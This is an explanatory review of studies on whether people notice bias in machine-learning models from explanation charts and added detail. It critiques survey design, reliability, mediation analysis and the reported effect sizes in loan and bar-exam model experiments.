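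Omissions in free-text answers are hard to interpret. A participant who doesn't mention race may not have noticed it, may have thought it too obvious to mention, or may have just wanted to finish the survey. A direct question gets an answer from everyone, so researchers can compare the answers across charts, but it may also prompt people to think about bias when they otherwise wouldn't have.

Some researchers ask people to choose between models instead of rating one. Starke and colleagues found three studies that inferred perceived fairness from preferences between systems. They also describe a criminal justice experiment by Harrison and colleagues, in which people preferred an algorithm with equal false positive rates across groups to one with equal accuracy. Such choices show which kind of equality people prioritize when they can't have both. However, a comparison that spells out the differences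 can't test whether people would have noticed them on a chart. A forced choice also records a preference for one model even if the participant thinks both are badly biased.

Goyal and colleagues recorded participants' own decisions as well as their opinions. For each participant, they divided the approval rate for women by the approval rate for men, so a value of 1 means equal rates. Researchers can use this measure to identify people who call a model unfair but follow its advice anyway. If a participant's approval rates are equal, however, they can't tell from the ratio whether that person noticed the bias and corrected for it or had different ideas about who would repay.

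### Leading questions and habitual agreement

A question about bias can prompt people to look for it. Kaufman and colleagues' participants first read about discriminating factors after one scenario, so they may have been more alert to discrimination in the other six. The researchers also warn that seeing gender as a feature may have primed people to perceive bias. Rasel and colleagues' questionnaire is more leading. Before presenting any scenarios, they ask respondents whether they have heard of "algorithmic bias". Later they ask everyone "Why do you think this is unfair?", although one of the possible answers is that it's fair.

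Goyal and colleagues handled this better. They didn't mention fairness until participants had judged the first ten applicants, so those decisions show how people behaved without a prompt. Participants then judged ten more applicants, knowing that fairness was a concern. The first fairness rating was still partly prompted, because the statement itself mentioned gender.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Dodge and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues both used statements that describe the model as fair, so habitual agreement would look like a failure to notice bias. Kaufman and colleagues partly guard against this, because "yes" indicates bias on one of their four items and no bias on the other three. Someone who always answered "yes" would score 7 out of 28, and someone who always answered "no" would score 21. If two items ran in each direction, both would score 14.

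None of these three instruments offers "can't tell" as an answer, although people can often learn little from a few charts about how a model treats whole groups. On Goyal and colleagues' scale, people who can't tell might choose "neutral", which could also mean they think the model is moderately fair. On Kaufman and colleagues' items, they would have to guess. Rasel and colleagues include "not sure" in their question about the fairness of targeted advertising, but not in the one about ride fares.

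These faults matter less when researchers assign people to charts at random and compare average scores, because a leading question or a habit of agreeing should affect each group about equally. They matter more for claims about how many people noticed a bias or whether people consider a particular model fair, because those claims depend on how high the scores are, not just on the difference between groups.

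### Reliability and the lack of a standard scale

A score is reliable if it contains little random error, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For a score made up of several items, researchers often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha. When the items vary by similar amounts, it is approximately

alpha = (number of items × average correlation) / (1 + (number of items − 1) × average correlation)

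where the average correlation is between pairs of items. Four items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 1.2 / 1.9 = 0.63. An alpha of 1 would mean no random error.

Kaufman and colleagues refined their questions in two pilot studies with more than 200 people each, but they report no reliability coefficient for the bias score. An alpha for all 28 answers wouldn't be very informative. With the same average correlation of 0.3, it would be 8.4 / 9.1 = 0.92, but much of that consistency could come from people repeating themselves. It would be more useful to test whether answers to the four items agree within a scenario.

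Even when the items differ, a high alpha can be misleading, because some items may be redundant. Dodge and colleagues report alphas of 0.95 and 0.98 for their measures of attitudes to machine learning and to the use of race. Each measure averages five ratings on scales such as "unethical" to "ethical". By the formula above, an alpha of 0.98 for five ratings implies an average correlation of about 0.91. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues treated correlations of 0.8 or more as a sign that items might be redundant. Dodge and colleagues' fairness rating is a single item, so it has no alpha.

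No standard scale exists to solve these problems. Of the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, seven used single items and 16 adapted fairness scales designed for human decisions. None used a validated scale that covered several dimensions of fairness in automated decisions. Tolsdorf and colleagues later examined 43 studies that Starke's team had identified, and found even partial validation in only one.

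Tolsdorf and colleagues adapted a workplace fairness scale for a pilot survey about AI chatbots with 122 people in the US. The items were consistent enough to form one overall score, but answers no longer fell into separate groups matching the scale's original dimensions of fairness. If the same happens in other studies, "procedural" and "distributive" scores may both reflect a general impression of the system. Prior validation doesn't guarantee that a scale will work either, since an established scale of AI literacy performed so poorly in the same pilot that the researchers discarded it.

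*Perceived Fairness of the Machine Learning Development Process* (Mishra and Khazanchi, 2025) begins to develop a new scale, but it concerns how people build models, not how viewers judge a model from its explanations.

### The case for combining items

Despite these problems, combining several items is useful because any single answer is partly random. People misread questions or hesitate between two options, and these errors tend to cancel out in a total. Random error also makes real effects look smaller. The observed Cohen's d is roughly the true d multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. If a single item has a reliability of 0.3, a true d of 0.5 would appear as 0.27. A total of four such items would have a reliability of 0.63, and the same effect would appear as 0.40.

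A combined score also reduces the risk of false alarms. If researchers test four unrelated items separately at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one appears significant when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance is lower for related items, such as those that Correll and colleagues used, but their result for race still needs caution. Its p-value was 0.035, so a difference at least that large would occur 3.5% of the time if nothing had changed. A common correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

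The gain in reliability depends on the items measuring the same thing. An item about missing features may add more noise than information to a measure of perceived discrimination. Kaufman and colleagues' score could instead be defended as a checklist, which doesn't need a high alpha. Fever and a rash, for example, can both count towards a diagnosis even if they rarely occur together.

But a checklist like this also counts objections to the model that aren't about bias. A participant who wanted the bank to consider credit history and thought occupation was unnecessary would score 14 out of 28, the same as Leo, without considering sex as a factor.

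## How chart design changes perceived bias

Ten of the eleven surveys in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* show the same unfair loan model, and only the chart changes. The measured disparity is therefore the same in all ten, so any difference in their average bias ratings must come from the chart, from differences between the people who saw each chart, or from chance.

### The charts, the model and the participants

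Kaufman and colleagues collected 26 charts from 20 publicly available tools that explain single decisions, leaving out tools that explain only in words. They described each chart by 27 yes-or-no properties. Some concern how the chart shows a feature's contribution to the prediction, for example by colour, bars, position or printed numbers. Others concern whether it gives a base value, groups feature values into ranges, or shows what the model would predict in other cases. One especially important property turned out to be whether the chart states the size and direction of each contribution explicitly, as a labelled bar does, or leaves viewers to work them out, as a curve does.

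For the main comparison, the researchers chose six charts that together cover most of these properties: SHAP's waterfall and force plots, LIME, ELI5, ceteris-paribus profiles and Anchors. To remove some differences unrelated to design, they kept each applicant's features in the same order and with the same contributions in every chart, using SHAP's order by default. The comparison therefore tests the charts' layouts rather than the methods behind them. For example, people who saw the LIME chart saw LIME's layout, but not necessarily the numbers LIME would have calculated.

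The researchers trained the model on five of the 14 features in the Census Income dataset, which covers 48,842 people. The dataset includes incomes but no loans, so they based the loan recommendations on predicted income. They calculated that 31% of men and 11% of women in the data had the favourable outcome. In a test set, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The gap grew only slightly, from 20 to about 23 percentage points, but women's rate fell from about a third of men's to about a seventeenth.

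The seven scenarios (three men, three women and a matched pair) used real people from the dataset. The researchers formed the pair by searching for a man and a woman who were identical in every other feature but received different recommendations. Anyone who read those two decisions correctly had proof of direct bias, whichever chart they saw. The charts therefore differed mainly in how easy it was to notice the evidence of bias.

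The researchers recruited 825 people online, 75 for each survey, and kept 818 after quality checks. Of these, 438 took part in the six-chart comparison and 380 in later experiments. About three-quarters had at most a beginner's knowledge of machine learning. Each participant completed a tutorial about a model that predicts whether to wear a coat, then saw one type of chart. The researchers don't report whether they assigned people to the surveys at random. Without random assignment, the groups may have differed before they saw any charts.

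### Results for the six charts

After each scenario, participants answered three kinds of comprehension question: whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards "yes" or "no". They also answered five questions about trust and the four yes-or-no questions about bias. The table gives the average totals. Perceived bias is scored out of 28, but the ranges of the other two scores are unclear.

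| Chart | States each push explicitly | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP force plot | Yes | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| LIME | Yes | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| ELI5 | Yes | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | Yes | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| Anchors | No | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |
| Ceteris-paribus profile | No | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |

Chart type significantly predicted all three scores (p < 0.001 for comprehension, 0.004 for perceived bias and 0.03 for trust). The higher a chart ranked on perceived bias, the lower it ranked on trust, without exception. Charts that ranked higher on perceived bias also tended to rank higher on comprehension. The four explicit charts averaged 39.0 on comprehension and 13.9 on perceived bias, against 23.5 and 11.2 for the other two.

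Kaufman and colleagues suggest that simpler charts with explicit pushes make bias easier to perceive. The six-chart comparison alone can't confirm this. Ceteris-paribus profiles and Anchors both show how the model would treat alternative cases, which could also explain their low bias ratings. With 27 properties and only six charts, many other explanations would fit the averages equally well.

Part of the difference in comprehension comes from the choice of questions. LIME's score of 41.2 consists of 7.7 points for reading the decision, 5.7 for finding the most important feature and 27.8 for identifying which way the features pushed the prediction. Two-thirds of the score therefore comes from identifying direction, which only four of the six charts show explicitly. The researchers acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles aren't designed to show importance and that other questions might suit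 them better. For example, a participant could be asked what the model would predict if a female applicant were male, which a ceteris-paribus profile shows directly and a waterfall plot doesn't.

That question is also the one most relevant to direct bias, yet ceteris-paribus profiles had the lowest perceived bias and the highest trust. If ratings depended only on how much evidence of direct bias a chart contains, these profiles should have scored near the top for perceived bias. Perhaps people overlooked the graph for sex among the other four, or couldn't interpret it. Or perhaps seeing alternatives made the model seem more reasonable.

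Participants' comments don't resolve the puzzle. When asked what had helped them answer the fairness questions, 48 participants named alternative examples as most useful and 33 as least useful. The equivalent counts were 143 and 26 for colour, and 7 and 41 for the base value. Participants were also poor judges of how well they had understood the charts. The correlation between self-rated and measured comprehension was 0.33, so self-ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in measured comprehension.

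### The same SHAP values drawn in two ways

The waterfall plot and the force plot show the same base value, feature contributions and final score, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of layout. Their average bias ratings were 12.6 and 15.0, a difference of 2.4 points, or about half the range across the six charts. That would be a surprisingly large effect if it came only from placing the bars side by side instead of stacking them.

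However, Kaufman and colleagues report no test of this difference. They report only the overall test, which shows that the six averages probably aren't all equal, but not which ones differ. A rough check is possible from the published figures, although what follows is an original calculation, not a published result. With 73 people per chart, the six averages and the p-value of 0.004 imply that individual scores typically lay about 7.6 points from their chart's average. The standard error of a difference between two charts, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is then

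7.6 × √(2/73) ≈ 1.26

The difference between the two SHAP plots is 1.9 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 and a Cohen's d of about 0.3. But six charts can form 15 pairs, and correcting for 15 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0033. The 4.5-point difference between the force plot and the ceteris-paribus profile would meet this threshold, but the SHAP difference wouldn't. It may be real, but the study is too small to establish it.

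If the force plot does make people see more bias, better understanding of the chart is probably not the reason. Its comprehension score was a point lower than the waterfall plot's, and an independent study by Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, also found it harder to read. In that study, 267 people received explanations of predicted house prices. Each person used two of three charts (a plain bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot) and answered nine questions about each.

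People did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, but worse with force plots. On basic questions, such as which features mattered most, the odds of a correct answer with a force plot were about half those with a bar chart. The disadvantage was largest when people saw the force plot first, and mostly disappeared when they had already used another chart. Collaris and colleagues then tested redesigned versions on 279 more people, with changes such as moving positive contributions to the right of the force plot, but overall performance didn't improve.

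Collaris and colleagues didn't measure perceived bias, so their results can't show whether confusion makes people suspicious. They do show that people can read a chart correctly and still misunderstand what it means. Two of their questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. On one, 91% of participants predicted a rise or a fall, although nobody can tell which from SHAP values alone. Viewers of a loan chart might similarly assume that the bar for sex shows what would change if the applicant were a man. None of the comprehension questions in the loan study would reveal this mistake.

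### What the mediation analysis can show

Across the six charts, people who understood more tended to trust the model less, with a correlation of −0.28. To explain this, Kaufman and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an association into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't. Here the third variable, or mediator, is perceived bias. The analysis fits two equations:

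perceived bias = constant + 0.27 × comprehension

trust = constant + 0.05 × comprehension − 2.35 × perceived bias

The indirect effect of comprehension on trust, through perceived bias, is 0.27 × (−2.35) = −0.63. The direct effect is 0.05, which isn't significantly different from zero (p = 0.49). On average, a person who scores 10 points higher on comprehension would score 2.7 points higher on perceived bias, which is associated with 6.3 points less trust. The direct effect offsets only 0.5 points of that. The researchers interpret this to mean that understanding the charts makes the bias more apparent, which then reduces trust.

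The figures fit this account, but they also fit others. The researchers controlled which chart people saw, but only measured their comprehension, perceived bias and trust in the model. If careful readers also tend to be more suspicious of automated lending, they would answer more comprehension questions correctly, and their suspicion would lead them to report more bias and less trust. The analysis could then produce the same numbers even if understanding a chart never changed anyone's opinion of the model.

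In the study, participants who expected the model to give them a loan perceived less bias and trusted it more, so this expectation was one influence on both. People could also call the model unfair because they already distrust it. The questions overlap too. Someone with a bad general impression of the model might reject both "This model is fair", which counts towards perceived bias, and "This model is accurate", which counts towards trust.

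Randomly assigning people to charts wouldn't remove these problems. According to *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010), hidden causes can still affect both the mediator and the outcome when an experiment randomises only the treatment. The assumption that there are no such causes can't be tested directly, so the paper describes a sensitivity analysis as essential for examining how well the result would hold up if they existed. Kaufman and colleagues don't report one.

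If perceived bias connects comprehension to trust, an indirect effect should appear in the data, but finding one doesn't prove that the connection exists. *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* makes this argument and calls the link from mediator (here, perceived bias) to outcome (trust) "necessarily correlational".

The equations also don't explain the difference between the two SHAP plots. Comprehension was a point lower for the force plot than for the waterfall plot, so the first equation predicts that its perceived bias would be about 0.3 points lower. It was actually 2.4 points higher. Unless that difference is due to chance, something other than comprehension must be affecting the ratings.

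### Two experiments that change the chart

Kaufman and colleagues then altered the charts. In their first experiment, they added explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profile. When viewers pointed at a graph, a small table showed the feature's contribution. In an example from the published version of *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, an age of 55 contributes +0.07. The chart still showed the alternative cases, so the experiment could separate their effect from that of the explicit values.

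In their third experiment, the researchers made two versions of a chart that combined LIME's probability bar and feature table with a bar like the force plot's. The version meant to lower perceived bias showed a ceteris-paribus graph whenever viewers pointed at a feature. The version meant to raise it left out these graphs and removed the axes to make the chart simpler.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's d.

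| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to a ceteris-paribus profile | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| Using the composite with extra graphs instead of the simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.20 |

Adding explicit values had a much larger effect on comprehension than on perceived bias. If individual scores varied as much as in the six-chart comparison, the d of 0.22 for perceived bias is about 1.7 points out of 28, which would raise the ceteris-paribus profile from 10.5 to about 12.2, close to Anchors and the waterfall plot. The result supports the idea that explicit values increase perceived bias, but it doesn't show that better comprehension is the reason. A printed number beside "sex" makes the comprehension questions easier to answer and also draws attention to sex, and either effect could have raised the bias rating.

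The composite charts are better evidence that bias ratings can change while both the model and people's comprehension stay almost the same. Puzzlingly, as in the six-chart comparison, the version with more direct evidence of sex bias received the lower bias rating, even though its extra graphs included one for sex. The versions differed in both their graphs and their axes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

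Kaufman and colleagues think these results support the view that perceived bias reduces trust. But the extra graphs might have made the model seem more open, which could have both increased people's trust and made them less inclined to call it biased.

### How certain the effects are

The p-values for these experiments look too small for the number of participants. The researchers report p < 0.001 for the effect of explicit values on perceived bias, but with 75 people in each group, an effect size of d = 0.22 would normally give a p-value of about 0.18. Reaching 0.001 would take roughly 450 people per group. They used a rank-based test, which can give somewhat different results from this approximation, but the discrepancy is very large.

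One possible explanation is that the tests counted each participant's answers to the seven scenarios separately. That would give about 525 observations per group, enough for p < 0.001. But one person's seven answers about the same model aren't independent, so the p-values would make the results look more certain than they are.

Treating each participant as a single observation gives the following approximate 95% ranges for the true effects:

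- Explicit values on comprehension: 0.35 to 1.01
- Explicit values on perceived bias: −0.10 to 0.54
- Extra graphs on perceived bias: −0.59 to 0.05

Only the range for comprehension excludes zero. The ranges are rough, and averaging each person's seven answers would reduce random error, which could make the other effects clearer. Still, the evidence for each is probably weaker than the published p-values suggest. Another weakness of the first experiment is that the researchers reused the earlier survey for the unmodified profile instead of recruiting both groups together.

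A larger study offers better evidence that format can affect how people respond to bias, although it didn't use explanation charts. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 1,326 people who repeatedly chose between two investment models. The fair model gave men and women the same return, while the other had a higher average return but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, and the other 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants who read the returns as text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw bar charts.

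Gaba and colleagues suggest that numbers in text make it easier to work out the gap between men and women, while bars draw attention to the largest return. In a follow-up with 410 people, they tested eight wordings and four styles of bar chart. Participants behaved similarly across the wordings and across bar charts with different colours and orientations. This suggests that format matters most when it changes which comparison people make. However, people's choice of model doesn't show how biased they thought it was, because some who chose the unfair model may have noticed the gap and preferred the higher return.

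### Noticing bias or becoming suspicious

If explicit values do raise perceived bias, they might do so by helping people detect how the model treats women, or by making people more suspicious of any model. The invented scores below show why testing only an unfair model can't distinguish between these explanations.

| Chart | Unfair model | Fair model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chart | 12 | 11 | 1 |
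| Chart that helps people detect bias | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Chart that makes people suspicious | 15 | 14 | 1 |

Both new charts raise the unfair model's bias rating from 12 to 15, but only the chart that aids detection makes people better at telling the models apart. The other chart makes viewers more suspicious in general, so although they are right about the unfair model, they would have said much the same about a fair one.

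The six-chart comparison and the two experiments tested differences between chart designs only on unfair models. Kaufman and colleagues describe the effect of explicit values as "more accurate detection of bias", but a higher bias rating for an unfair model isn't enough to show greater accuracy. Their second experiment included a fairer model, but with only one chart design.

Suspicion is a serious possibility because the charts showed only five features, which made sex hard to miss. Gender bias in AI is also a familiar topic, so participants may have reacted to the word "sex" without considering how the model used it. If so, a design that makes every feature more prominent would raise bias ratings even if the model gave sex almost no weight. The same design might have little effect for a model with dozens of features, or with a less familiar source of bias such as a proxy.

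The study has some evidence that viewers detected the model's bias. People who understood the charts better perceived more bias, and adding explicit values increased both understanding and perceived bias. But ceteris-paribus graphs, which show the effect of sex most directly, were associated with lower bias ratings in both the six-chart comparison and the composite chart. This is hard to explain if ratings depend mainly on detecting bias, unless most viewers couldn't read the graphs.

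A study with four groups could separate the two explanations by pairing each of two charts with both a fair and an unfair model. Researchers would then compare the difference between the two models' ratings across the charts. In the invented table, the chart that aids detection widens this difference by 7 − 1 = 6 points, while the chart that makes people suspicious doesn't widen it.

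## How irrelevant detail makes an unfair model look fair

Extra information can also make people less suspicious of an unfair model. Correll and colleagues tested this with their bar exam model, which predicts that Black men will fail the licensing test for US lawyers and that everyone else will pass. Participants who saw accurate but superfluous information about the model supported it more than those who saw very little information. The paper's title uses the term "trust junk" for such material, meaning visualizations that raise trust but have no meaningful connection to the model or its data.

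### How such a crude rule can be 93.7% accurate

Correll and colleagues' model is 93.7% accurate, which is worse than predicting that everyone passes the bar. LSAC's *Predictors of Bar Passage* (1998) followed 23,086 people who started law school in the US in 1991, and 21,886 of them eventually passed, so that prediction would be right 94.8% of the time.

The 1.1-point difference comes entirely from Black men. Changing their prediction from "pass" to "fail" corrects the errors for those who failed and creates new errors for those who passed:

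loss of accuracy = (Black men who passed − Black men who failed) / everyone

A loss of 1.1% of 23,086 people means about 254 more Black men passed than failed. LSAC reports a pass rate of 77.6% for Black candidates, and no difference between men and women overall. If Black men also passed at 77.6%, there were about 460 of them, because 460 × (0.776 − 0.224) ≈ 254. The table uses this estimate, which was calculated for this report.

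| | Black men | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 460 | 22,626 | 23,086 |
| Passed | 357 | 21,529 | 21,886 |
| Failed | 103 | 1,097 | 1,200 |
| Model's prediction | Fail | Pass | |
| Correct predictions | 103 (22%) | 21,529 (95%) | 21,632 (93.7%) |

The model predicts that no Black men will pass and that everyone else will, whether or not they really would. It therefore fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal error rates by the largest possible margin. It is wrong about more than three-quarters of Black men, but they make up only 2% of the data, so these errors barely affect its overall accuracy.

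Considering race and sex separately makes the disparity look much smaller. The model fails about 34% of Black candidates and nobody else. If half of all candidates were men, it would fail about 4% of men and no women.

### Support for the model

Correll and colleagues' three groups had 28, 27 and 28 people. One group saw the barest explanation, and the others also saw extra facts that were true but didn't help justify the model's predictions. Participants agreed with the model 82.6% of the time when they saw the added detail and 69.5% when they didn't. The detail also made participants trust the model more and think better of it in other ways.

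A 13-point rise in agreement is large, given that the extra facts were no reason to rely on the model. But agreeing with the model isn't always a mistake, since it is right about most people, and agreeing with its errors doesn't always mean accepting its discrimination. By the estimates above, it makes 1,454 errors in the full data, and in 1,097 of them it predicts that someone who isn't a Black man will pass, but they fail. Predicting that everyone passes would produce those errors too. The most worrying kind of agreement is accepting a prediction that a Black man will fail when he would have passed.

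The 2026 viewpoint article *Healthy skepticism in AI* notes that research on visualizing AI models has traditionally tried to enhance trust, and argues that it should also support skepticism. By that standard, higher trust in an unfair model like this one is a bad outcome.

### Fairness ratings and suspicion

The results for perceived fairness are weaker. On the item about race, the average rating was 3.9 out of 7 in the condition with the least detail and 4.8 with added detail (p = 0.035). The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the detail moved the average from about neutral to slightly favourable. Both averages were well above the very low rating that the model deserves.

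The items on gender, overall bias and ethics showed no significant difference, and the race result wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for testing four items. If its p-value came from comparing two groups of 28, Cohen's d would be about 0.58, with a 95% range from roughly 0.04 to 1.11, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

The detail may still have affected the other three ratings, because with groups of this size a true d of 0.5 would reach significance less than half the time. The gender item may also have been a poor test, since even someone who knew the rule might reasonably consider it less unfair by gender than by race.

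The free-text answers suggest that the ratings had little to do with understanding the model. Only three of the 83 participants partly understood its rule, and nobody fully identified it. In the condition with the least detail, 12 of 28 people raised race or gender, so at least nine of them were suspicious without understanding even part of the rule. Their suspicion was correct, and the added detail may have made people less suspicious by reassuring them or by giving them something else to look at.

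Correll and colleagues' claim that superfluous data can produce unjustified trust is reasonable for this model. A test of one model with 83 people is not enough to support the title's broader claim about "highly discriminatory predictive models". For perceived fairness, the evidence is one borderline result out of four. The experiment, like the comparisons of loan charts, had no fair model, so the detail may have made people more favourable towards any model.

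### Feeling informed about a decision

Earlier work had found that people respond well to more information. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, randomly assigned 397 people to one of four descriptions of a refused home loan. Each description added information to the one before it. All four were in words, so chart design couldn't affect the results.

Participants rated informational fairness (here, whether they had received an adequate explanation) and the system's trustworthiness, each from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked what information participants were missing to judge whether the procedures were fair. The last column shows the share who said nothing was missing or left the question blank.

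| Information provided | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| The applicant's 11 features | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Also a ranking of the features by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Also three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

Ratings of informational fairness rose by a Cohen's d of about 0.9 from the first description to the last, and ratings of trustworthiness rose by about 0.5. Listing the features alone made no significant difference to either. Part of the overall rise may have come from telling people that the decision was automated, which every description except the first did.

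Schoeffer and colleagues deliberately asked people to rate whether they had enough information to assess the system, not whether its procedures or outcomes were fair. A person could give the top rating for this "informational fairness" because the explanation made it obvious that the system was discriminating. The ratings also can't be compared with a measured disparity, because the researchers checked the model for problems only informally.

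Still, the last column is a warning. Each participant saw two refused applicants and no approved ones, and none of the descriptions included approval rates for men and women. The fullest description was helpful for judging the procedure, since it listed the features and showed which mattered most. It was almost useless for judging whether outcomes differed between groups, yet 78% of the people who saw it asked for nothing more. (Some of them may have left the question blank out of boredom.)

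Gender ranked last in importance among the 11 features, and many participants felt better about the system when they learned this. One suggested that a small role for gender was good. However, co-applicant income ranked fourth and marital status sixth, and either could act as a proxy for gender. A low rank for gender is evidence against strong direct bias, but people can infer little from it about indirect bias.

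More information also led some people to assume that the system used gender with malicious intent, simply because gender was on the list. When Schoeffer and colleagues analysed the ratings together, more information was associated with higher trust through informational fairness (+0.29), but also with slightly lower trust directly (−0.09). They suspect that seeing objectionable features limited the rise in trust. This analysis has the same weakness as the mediation analysis of the loan charts, because the researchers didn't control how well informed people felt.

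### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People may feel well informed partly because they fill gaps in an explanation without noticing. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease. For each kind, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

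Participants could check only one of the two statements against the explanation. For example, a bar chart of overall feature importance showed how much a model relied on glucose, body mass index and other measurements. Participants could use it to check whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher body mass index would increase the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the prediction.

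When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of answers were correct for a map showing how the prediction changed with two features, and 68% for feature importance. For counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the prediction, 53% were correct, and for the model's full structure, 50%.

People were much worse at recognising what they couldn't infer from the explanations. Accuracy was highest with counterfactuals, at 39%, little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. Those who understood more of the information in the explanations were no better at recognising what was missing.

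When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. But when explanations of feature importance or the model's structure didn't give enough information, people who misread them were more confident than those who recognised their limits.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their evidence is mixed. Feature importance and the two-feature map were easy to understand and easy to over-interpret, while counterfactuals were harder to understand and people over-interpreted them less. But the model's full structure was the hardest to understand, and people still over-interpreted it more than counterfactuals. The safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation contains doesn't stop people from inferring too much from it.

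The same mistake could easily affect fairness ratings, though the study didn't cover bias. Someone who sees a short bar for sex might feel sure that a loan model approves men and women at similar rates. Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing an explanation's limitations would be enough, because there are too many to list. They suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, though they didn't test this.

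### Whether the detail is about how groups fare

These results seem to conflict with *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, where adding explicit attributions seemed to raise perceived bias. In Correll and colleagues' experiment, adding information made the model look fairer, at least on race. Both effects are uncertain, so the conflict may not be real. If it is, the most likely explanation is that only the attributions were relevant to bias. A number beside "sex" on a loan chart is evidence about how the model treats men and women. Superfluous facts about a bar exam model provide no such evidence, but they still make the explanation seem more complete.

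The low bias ratings for ceteris-paribus graphs count against this account, because those graphs are highly relevant to direct bias. Relevant information may help only if viewers can read it. Or the amount of material may matter more than its content. People viewed the model less favourably when shown the simpler composite loan chart or Correll and colleagues' barest explanation, which would fit with detail either reassuring viewers or distracting them.

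Daish and colleagues provide some evidence that people can use information about how a model treats different groups. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus charts of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. Most of this improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced, since adding the charts made only a marginal difference. The charts also showed random numbers rather than the measured bias of a real model, and the study measured how fair people's decisions were, not whether they judged the AI correctly.

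A direct test would vary the relevance of the added information while keeping its amount the same. Participants could see an explanation of a bar exam model on its own, with a table of predicted pass rates for each combination of race and sex, or with an equally large and readable table unrelated to race or sex. Half would judge Correll and colleagues' model, and the other half would judge a model that predicts failure for a random 2% of every group. The second model would make about as many "fail" predictions as the first and be 93.0% accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues proposed a similar contrast between a trustworthy and an untrustworthy system.

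If relevance matters more than the amount of detail, the table of pass rates should lower the discriminatory model's fairness ratings but not the other model's. The unrelated table should either raise both models' ratings or leave both unchanged. If the amount of detail matters more, the two tables should have similar effects.

Such an experiment would need far more people than Correll and colleagues had. Suppose the gap between the two models' ratings is half a standard deviation (the typical spread of ratings) larger with one table than with the other. Detecting this difference four times out of five would take about 125 people in each of the six groups, or 750 in total. With 28 per group, the difference would have to be about twice as large to be detected as often.

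## Whether ratings change when the model becomes fairer

Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, propose that a good explanation raises perceived fairness if and only if the system is fair. This criterion distinguishes detecting a model's bias from being suspicious of every model. They object to the common view that explanations should make people more positive about a system, because a more positive view is justified only if the system is fair.

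### A criterion for explanations

Schoeffer and Kuehl designed a study to apply this criterion, but their paper describes work in progress and has no results. They planned to train two models on 480 past home loan applications. The fair model would satisfy demographic parity between men and women, while the unfair one would decide solely or mostly by gender. Each participant would see several refusals by one of the models, explained in one of four styles that Binns and colleagues had used:

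- Input influence lists the features and how each one affected the decision.
- Counterfactual explanations, which the researchers call "sensitivity", give the change in each feature that would have altered the decision.
- Case-based explanations show the most similar past case in the training data.
- Demographic explanations give outcome statistics for people in the same categories as the applicant, such as age group or gender.

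Two models and four styles make eight groups. A control group would get no explanation, only a short text saying that an automated system had refused someone a loan. The invented ratings below, where 10 means completely fair, show why this group matters.

| Explanation | Fair model | Unfair model | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
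| C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The difference between the two models' ratings measures viewers' sensitivity, meaning how well they tell the models apart. The average of the two ratings reflects their general tendency to call models fair or biased. Explanation D only makes people more positive. B and C both help people tell the models apart to some extent, but B also reassures them about the unfair model, and C makes them suspicious of the fair one. Only A meets the criterion. Without the control group, A, B and C would all seem to work, because people shown any of them rate the fair model higher than the unfair one.

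The criterion also depends on what "fair" means. When base rates differ between groups, a useful model that satisfies demographic parity can't also have equal error rates, so a participant who cares most about errors could reasonably call the "fair" model unfair. Schoeffer and Kuehl therefore planned to check that participants accepted the definition of fairness in use.

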